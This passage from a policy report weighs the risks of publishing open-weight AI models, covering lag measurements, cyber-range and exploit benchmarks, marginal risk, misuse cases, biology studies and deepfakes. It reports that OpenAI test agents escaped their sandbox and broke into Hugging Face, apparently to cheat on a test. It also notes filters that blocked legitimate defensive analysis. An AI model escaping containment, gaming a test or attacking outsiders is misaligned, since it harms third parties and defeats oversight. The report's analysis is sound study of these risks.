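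The trade would also help pay for open models. Laboratories already earn money from closed models, so by the time a laboratory published an older model, its customers might have covered much of the cost of training it.

The Manhattan Institute accepts that each release would have to beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish and not threaten the developer's intellectual property. It thinks such models exist, but that the range is narrow. If the best Chinese model trails the frontier by only about three months, an American laboratory would have to publish a very recent model to beat it, and that might be the kind of model whose cyber abilities worry evaluators.

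If the laboratory failed the evaluation and kept its antitrust protection without publishing anything, the public would get little in return. If failing meant losing the protection, the laboratory would have a strong reason to press the evaluator for a pass. The evaluator would need enough independence to resist that pressure, and the schedule would need to allow for delays.

Laboratories may refuse to publish strong models in exchange for the right to cooperate. Publishing a strong model would create a cheap substitute for their own services, and competitors could distil it without an account. Laboratories would accept only if the right to cooperate was worth more to them than the lost sales, or if they could meet the requirement with a model too weak to take many customers. Cooperation against theft and dangerous failures may also benefit the public even without open releases, and making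 it conditional on them could mean that neither happens.

Smaller open-model developers could lose as well. Mistral and Reflection AI need investors or paying customers, who would be harder to attract if the richest laboratories regularly gave away comparable models. Customers would have better open models, but fewer independent companies might be able to afford to make them.

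## How far open models trail closed ones

The Manhattan Institute's proposal works only if American labs publish models recent enough to beat the Chinese ones. How recent they must be depends on the lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. The lag also determines how long defenders have to prepare for a dangerous capability before anyone can download it. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three months and a little over seven months, and they differ largely because evaluators used different tests.

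### How evaluators measure the lag

An evaluator takes an open model's score on a test and finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two releases:

lag = open model's release date − release date of the first closed model to reach its score.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in June and found that GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached in March, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The lag measures only the age of the closed model that GLM-5.2 had matched, so it doesn't reflect this nine-point gap.

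The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May, it calculated that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average at three months and 7 points.

Closed models improve in jumps, so a small change in an open model's score can change the lag by months. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro about 153 that November. On these figures, Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score at least as high as K2.6, which puts the lag at five months. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, that model would have been GPT-5, and the lag would have been over eight months. Epoch's margin of error for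 K2.6 is wider than two points, running from 148.4 to 159.3.

A lag of the same length also means a larger gap in ability when closed models are improving faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At the older rate, an open model eight months behind the best closed model could complete tasks half as long. At the newer rate, a lag of only 4.7 months would produce the same gap. Open models could therefore cut their lag from eight months to five and still end up slightly further behind in ability.

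### Why the choice of test matters

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched the overall performance of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for examinations. It estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model together. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a question's difficulty, the model's chance of success is

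1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of completing a task, a model 400 points ahead would succeed about 91 percent of the time.

A combined score can hide large differences between tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, they scored 41.7 and 78.0 percent. The gap may be wider on PortBench because porting is harder, and also because developers can train on public problems, deliberately or not, but have never seen PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. On three school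 mathematics tests, every model in the comparison scored at least 95 percent, so those tests could hardly show a gap.

The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep judged GLM-5.2 to be on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Lawfare describes an independent evaluation that found Kimi K2.5 competitive on structured security tasks with closed models one or two months older, but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

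### AISI's study of July 2026

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had relied on external data to put the general gap at four to eight months. In July 2026 it published its own measurements for cyber skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen tasks were suited to someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight to an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

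GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the July comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months.

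AISI uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine its skills in a complete attack, which narrow tasks don't show. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model even when it came out.

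V4-Pro's lag on the range was therefore more than seven months, although AISI's headline figure is four to seven months for both models. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because the next step is too difficult or because it can't sustain a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspects that open models sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones, even when they look strong. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells proprietary models.

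The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but this would be useful only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeded.

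AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't adjust its setup to get their best performance. The ranges had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The study covers only cyber skills, and AISI warns that it can't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

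AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, after Moonshot launched it but before the weights came out. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for milestones ranging from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target.

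Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, while the leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so for 20 on average.

On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it initial access.

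The evaluators switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap is therefore smaller in practice than these scores suggest for an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards.

UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. Small differences on that benchmark deserve little weight, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in a CAISI report two weeks earlier, three points lower than in the joint assessment.

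### GLM-5.3 and the later estimates

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model and reports that scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled.

Several organisations compared GLM-5.3 with closed models. Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, cover finding flaws (on the CyberGym benchmark) and exploiting them. Anthropic also used the exploitation benchmark ExploitBench but counted only complete exploits, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, which ran simulated attacks with several stages that depended on one another. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks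 in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) adds Irregular's result for GPT-6 Astra, which came from a different set of scenarios.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% | KrASIA |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench score) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | KrASIA |
| Complete exploits (ExploitBench attempts) | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Kumari |
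| Multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 scenarios | The Straits Times |

GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at finding flaws but well behind the newest closed models at exploiting them. It nearly matched Mythos Preview, which was about four months older. In Irregular's tests, it followed a progression the company first saw in GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times. But on 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the model six to seven months behind on a version of the capabilities index for cyber tasks.

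Memorized training data can also inflate scores. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training. Closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether memorization makes the lag look longer or shorter.

### Testing the forecast

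AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. If the estimate is right, an open model should have completed it between August and November.

Judged by its best attempt, Kimi K3 caught up in July, in less than four months and slightly faster than the forecast, but its average was still behind. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both averaged around 22 steps in the spring, five more than Kimi K3, and completed the range in three and two attempts out of ten, respectively, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview on complete exploits, which suggests that by August open models had matched one of the skills closed models had in April. But building an exploit is only part of attacking a network, so that result doesn't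 show whether GLM-5.3 would have reached step 22.

One success in ten runs is also weak evidence of how often Kimi K3 would succeed. A model with a 3 percent success rate would succeed at least once in ten runs about a quarter of the time. The best attempt matters most when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but the average is a better guide when a failed attempt alerts the target's staff.

AISI has since tested closed models on a harder cyber range. On 1 December, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted attack path, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automatic protection on its machines but no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration mistake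 gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open models trail by four to seven months, one would solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. The lag could easily be longer this time, because GPT-6 Astra had to devise new techniques during the attack, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

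Supporters of publication often judge a model by its marginal risk, the harm its release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that researchers should establish what people could already do with search engines or closed models, and how well existing defences would work, before blaming an open model for a danger. They found that the research of the time was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

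The calculation is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not.

The case for release is stronger when an equally capable model is already downloadable. Suppose criminals do $100 million of damage a year with a published model, and a second developer then publishes one with the same abilities. Unless the new model is cheaper or easier to use, the damage stays at $100 million and the marginal risk is close to zero. Withholding the second model would then deprive the public of its benefits without reducing the damage.

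The same reasoning misleads when every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a government allows any model that adds no more than 10 percent to the damage criminals can do with the models already published. After eight such releases, the annual damage is

$100 million × 1.1⁸ = $214 million.

It has more than doubled, though every developer kept to the rule.

The baseline for judging new open models moved during 2026. Kimi K3 got six steps further through AISI's range than GLM-5.2 on average, and GLM-5.3 then more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation scores. An evaluator would have found a smaller increase by comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 than with GLM-5.2, because Moonshot had published Kimi K3 in between.

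A government that sets rules for all developers could avoid this by comparing every new model with what people could download on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. It needs a fixed date because it can influence the whole series of releases. For a single developer's decision, the latest open models are the right baseline, because withholding its own model wouldn't remove everyone else's.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so an open model that matched it would give most attackers capabilities they didn't have before. The first open model to reach a dangerous level therefore carries most of the marginal risk, and a similar one published a month later adds little. This gives developers a reason to wait for another to publish first.

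### What the lag is worth to defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models, but they can't use all of it. If a software company waits a month for access to a new closed model and takes another month to find and repair a flaw, and a hospital then takes four months to install the update, the whole process takes six months. A five-month lag would leave the hospital exposed for a month, while a seven-month lag would let it finish a month early. The range of estimates for GLM-5.3 includes both lags.

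Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more hopeful about defence because the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated and argues that attackers move faster, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Delangue is right that defenders can reuse their work, but each organisation still has to install the defences.

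A security fix can help attackers if it becomes public before users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by holding back a finished model. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of its cyber abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to install an existing update, but not to replace a hospital's old equipment. In biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years, even seven months would help little.

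### What would happen if the leading labs published

The lag exists partly because leading labs keep their best models closed. If OpenAI published the weights of its newest model on launch day, the lag would fall to zero and defenders would lose their head start.

A lab can publish a weaker model without shortening open models' lag behind closed ones, as OpenAI did in August 2025. Its gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, about nine points below GPT-5, which came out two days later. In July, Alibaba had published a Qwen model that scores 145.8, so by these estimates gpt-oss-120b was not the strongest open model when it came out.

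Publishing on a fixed schedule, as the Manhattan Institute proposes, would cap the lag. If each laboratory released its best model after six months, the best open model could never be more than six months behind. Defenders would know the release date in advance, which they can't when the lag depends on how quickly a competitor catches up. But other developers could build on the published weights and might then match the next closed model sooner. The laboratories could also lose some of the revenue that pays for training, and the lag might then shrink because frontier progress had slowed.

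## Whether open models help attackers or defenders more

Once an open model catches up with the closed ones, defenders lose their head start, and attackers and defenders can use the same model. The effect then depends on how fast defenders can act on the model's findings, how many people it newly enables to attack, and whether the two sides gain equally. These factors differ between hacking, biology and sexual imagery.

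For hacking, a simple product shows how two of these effects combine:

successful attacks = attempts × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 20 percent succeed. A new open model triples the number of attempts, because less skilled people can now make them, but it also helps defenders fix enough flaws to halve the success rate. Successful attacks still rise from 200 to 300. Defenders would have to push the rate below about 6.7 percent to reduce the number of successful attacks. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either effect for a real model, so people argue from individual cases.

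### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved across several internal clusters of machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

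Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had breached it. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that they were its own (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, using a test based on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and the models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model of about the same size. Hugging Face believes the agents worked out that its site might host the solutions and were trying to cheat on the test, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

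Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions with closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, whose guardrails did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one. The staff then ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and no attack data or credentials left the company. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of days.

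Some coverage exaggerated the open model's part. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* says Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to "rein in" the agent, but Hugging Face says it used the model to analyse the log. By noze's account, Hugging Face had not pieced together its own alerts while the attack was running, and GLM-5.2 could not have made up for that afterwards.

The case is good evidence that filters on closed services can obstruct legitimate defence when it is most urgent, and that running a model on one's own machines avoids the problem. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The attack itself is weak evidence for or against publishing models, because OpenAI was running the models internally.

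A single breach can't show how often defenders face this obstacle. Hugging Face also has more chips and expertise than most victims. One reader commenting on its disclosure asked whether a small company would make any progress with a much smaller model. Another replied that four of Nvidia's desktop machines could run GLM-5.2. Many clinics and schools still couldn't manage that and would have to rent a copy.

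LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* offers a little evidence from other security work, in two informal comparisons by malware analysts. An analyst at Open Analysis Labs was so pleased with Kimi K3 that he wondered why he was paying Anthropic. Anna Pham of the security company Huntress gave K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same task. Claude finished sooner, but K3 made fewer than half as many calls to outside tools and found a technical clue that Claude had missed. One task proves little, and Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model, but K3 was evidently good enough for professionals to use.

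### Whether vetted access would have served as well

Defenders can get much of what they need without published weights, because closed laboratories could relax their filters for defenders whose identity they have checked. OpenAI did this after the break-in, when it admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, CNA reports. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, an OpenAI model would probably have handled the log at least as well as GLM-5.2, which was several months behind the best closed models.

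Vetted access would still have had drawbacks. Hugging Face would have had to apply before it knew it needed help. It would also have had to send live credentials and a record of its weaknesses to an outside company, possibly OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants stronger models for "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)", according to CNA. Any list of approved defenders is likely to miss some small hospitals and some of the volunteers who maintain widely used software.

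But a laboratory can't drop its filters for anyone who claims to be a defender, because attackers make the same claim. CNA notes that attackers in recent breaches obtained help from models by presenting the work as defensive. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, suggests that laboratories decide which customers get which capabilities instead of refusing everyone alike. This would remove much of the obstruction Hugging Face met, though customers would still have to send their data outside their own systems.

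Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage if capable models "remain available for attackers". Attackers do get capable models from several sources, but many of those models are closed.

### JadePuffer and other documented misuse

The agentic ransomware case that Sysdig reported in July has come up in the debate over open models, although nobody outside the operation knows what kind of model it used. In *JADEPUFFER*, Michael Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, calls it the first documented extortion campaign that a language model ran from start to finish. The agent entered a server through a known flaw, moved on to a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it diagnosed and fixed the problem within 31 seconds.

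A human still chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the initial credentials, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a stock example from developer documentation, though the operator may have controlled it. Later in July, Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the same operator had returned with ransomware designed to destroy trained AI models. This version kept the key recoverable. Clark puts the cost of rebuilding one encrypted model at $75,000 to $500,000.

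Sysdig recorded the agent's commands, which were full of the explanatory comments that language models tend to write, but it couldn't see the agent's configuration and didn't identify the model. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* suggests that the agent ran on stolen or rented access to commercial models. Sysdig's findings don't establish this. The agent did search the server for access keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and other services, but thieves may take such keys to sell. The case is therefore not evidence for or against open models.

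Anthropic has documented two larger operations that used its own closed models. In August 2025 it disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to extort at least 17 organisations, with demands from $75,000 to over $500,000. In November it reported an espionage campaign against about 30 targets by a group linked to the Chinese state. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected.

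Other reports describe attacks that used open models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands for infected machines, and linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28. In February 2026, Amazon's security staff reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls. A researcher who examined files from the attacker's server found that the services included DeepSeek and Claude. The South Korean bank breaches that the House committees cited also reportedly involved a DeepSeek model.

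An attacker reported to have used an open model may have accessed it through a hosting service instead of downloading it. The malware found in Ukraine used a copy of Qwen on Hugging Face's servers, and DeepSeek sells access to its models as a service. Hosts like these could in principle have spotted and stopped the abuse, as Anthropic did.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) presents a prototype, built by researchers at New York University, in which open models explored a victim's system, found sensitive files, wrote the attack code and composed a personalised ransom note. The models needed no jailbreak (a trick to get past a model's refusals). The security company ESET found a copy and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, but the researchers then identified it as theirs, and nobody had used it in an attack.

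### Why misuse of downloaded models goes uncounted

Anthropic discovered its two cases because it could see what its customers were doing. When an attacker uses a downloaded model, investigators must work from whatever the attacker leaves on the victim's machines. JadePuffer left hundreds of commands there, but Sysdig still couldn't identify the model. The Ukrainian case was easier because the malware contacted a named model over the internet. If the hackers had used Qwen privately to prepare their attack, investigators would probably have found no evidence of it.

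This makes counts of published incidents misleading. Suppose closed and open models each assist 100 attacks in a year. Providers of closed models notice 30 of theirs, while investigators identify an open model in only three of the 100 attacks that used one. Closed models would then look ten times as dangerous in the published record.

Criminal markets provide some evidence of whether attackers use open models. ZeroFox monitors these markets and finds brisk trade in chatbots that don't refuse requests, at about $50 a month or up to $220 for lifetime use. Some of these are open models sold under other names. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks traced one product sold as WormGPT to Mistral's open-weight Mixtral, and another to xAI's Grok, which was a closed service. ZeroFox had seen no ready-made kit for autonomous attacks on sale by August 2026. It thinks established ransomware groups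 are developing such tools for themselves and have no reason to advertise them.

The security company Halcyon counted 38 posts about AI on criminal forums in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, a rise that ZeroFox also cites. But posts are a poor measure of attacks, since criminals also discuss news and advertise products that don't work.

Criminals also sell stolen access to closed models, which weakens the claim that they depend on open ones. Someone with a stolen key can use a stronger model than any published one, at the owner's expense. But the provider can cancel the key, while an attacker who downloads an open model can keep using it. That advantage grows as open models improve.

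### Which side gains more in hacking

JadePuffer's victims could have stopped it without any AI. The maker of the software it entered first had patched the flaw in April 2025, over a year earlier, and one of the weaknesses it exploited later had been public since 2021. A model that finds new flaws would not have helped owners who had not dealt with known ones. Clark expects agents to make it almost free to try every known weakness on every neglected machine. Publishing powerful models is therefore likely to favour attackers wherever owners are slow to install patches.

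Software companies that maintain their products have an advantage over outsiders because they have deeper access to their own systems, as is also the case with fuzzers. They can often get vetted access to closed models too, so they depend less on published weights than smaller defenders do. Open models help defence most when an organisation hasn't been approved to use closed models or has data it can't send elsewhere.

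The number of new attackers is harder to judge. ZeroFox thinks agents will mainly add inexperienced criminals, not replace the established groups. The large groups make money by persuading victims that payment will restore their files, and an agent that loses the decryption key would ruin that business. ZeroFox estimates that new criminal techniques have usually taken 12 to 18 months to spread widely. If JadePuffer is the start of a similar spread, the increase in attackers would come between the middle of 2027 and early 2028.

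By then open models should be well beyond GLM-5.2, and beginners may not need much skill to use them. Defenders have roughly that long to deal with old flaws, which mostly takes staff and money. For now, the evidence suggests that open models help attackers more against neglected systems and may help defenders more in actively maintained software, but it is too limited to show which effect is larger.

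### Biology and the speed of defence

The argument for withholding weights is stronger in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software. An attacker would need to succeed only once in releasing a contagious virus, which would then spread by itself. Defenders would have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, develop a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine or drug, but it can't do much to shorten a clinical trial in which researchers have to wait to see who falls ill.

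Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, but it took until December for Britain to authorise the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time for developing a new vaccine to 100 days. Even in that time, infections that doubled every five days would double 20 times, growing about a millionfold, if nothing slowed them. Masks, ventilation and isolation would slow the spread, and countries can prepare them without knowing which virus is coming.

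This comparison counts time only from when the attacker is ready, and getting ready is difficult. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo without making anyone ill. Laboratory work requires practical skills that people usually learn by working beside someone experienced. The danger an open model adds therefore depends largely on whether it can replace that hands-on training.

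*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work in biology. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet for laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

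The trial is evidence against the fear that a chatbot can already turn any beginner into a virologist. But with only nine successes, it could easily have missed a substantial effect. If language models had doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The group with language models also did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62.

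The trial used models from mid-2025. The best open models passed that general level in the first half of 2026, so the result is a fair guide to what an open model could have offered a beginner then, but not to what Kimi K3.1 Pro offers now. The result also does not show how useful models are to trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step.

Tests on computers suggest the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that, on written and computational problems relevant to biosecurity, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also outperformed experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted. Nearly 90 percent of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. An attacker needs both knowledge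 and practical skill. Taken with the laboratory trial, these results suggest that models already help people a great deal with knowledge and planning but much less with hands-on work.

Publishing a model would also help biological defenders, since vaccine researchers could adapt it to their own data. But there are far fewer of them than people who defend computers, and most work for institutions that an AI lab can check, so vetted access to a closed model would reach a larger share of them than of computer defenders. Withholding a biologically dangerous model would therefore hinder defenders less than withholding one that is dangerous only in hacking, while releasing it by mistake could do much more harm. Researchers in poorer countries would bear most of the burden of withholding if approval favoured well-known institutions.

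### Sexual imagery

Open models have clearly caused harm through synthetic sexual imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets child abuse images removed from the internet, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. The foundation found that offenders favoured openly available image models such as Stable Diffusion, which they could run privately and retrain.

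Adults are victims too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons that make an image model reproduce a particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96 percent of the add-ons, and many were clearly intended for making sexual images. Most were built on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs.

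Closed services can cause the same harm on a large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. After a public outcry, xAI restricted the feature for every user. Stability AI can't restrict copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.

Victims of humiliating fake images gain almost nothing from having the image model themselves. They can't fix a weakness in their own photographs, and a better detector doesn't undo the humiliation once an image has spread. Open image models have many other uses, which may justify publishing them, but for this kind of abuse they help attackers almost entirely. Open language models may not have the same effect in hacking, because defenders can use them to fix vulnerabilities.

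### Observations that would favour each side

Supporters of publication would have a much stronger case on hacking if organisations with their own open models recovered from attacks faster than similar organisations with vetted access to closed ones. Their case would also be stronger if losses fell among both small and large organisations, even if attempted attacks rose. Evidence that volunteers were using open models to find flaws, and that users were installing the fixes before criminals could exploit those flaws, would show how publication had contributed.

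A rise in successful attacks by inexperienced groups soon after a major release would support withholding model weights, especially if the attacks relied on skills that earlier open models lacked. Computers seized from such groups would be particularly informative because they may contain downloaded models and records of their use, which investigators cannot get from a developer's logs or a victim's machines.

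In biology, researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with a current open model whose refusals they had removed. They would need about 640 novices, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. If the group with the model did no better, the case for withholding it would be weaker, though a separate trial with trained biologists would still be worthwhile. A clear increase would be a strong reason to withhold models that capable, because vaccines would still take months.

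## Whether safeguards can survive publication

Publishing a model would be much less dangerous if its safeguards kept working on other people's computers. Filters usually don't, because anyone who runs the model can leave them out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer, and excludes filters for this reason.

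OpenAI could undo an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it can't undo the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A lasting safeguard therefore has to be in the weights themselves and survive any changes people make to them.

### Why trained refusals are shallow

A model gains most of its knowledge before its developer trains it to refuse requests. Refusal training changes the model's outputs more than its knowledge, so a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus usually retains everything it learned about it.

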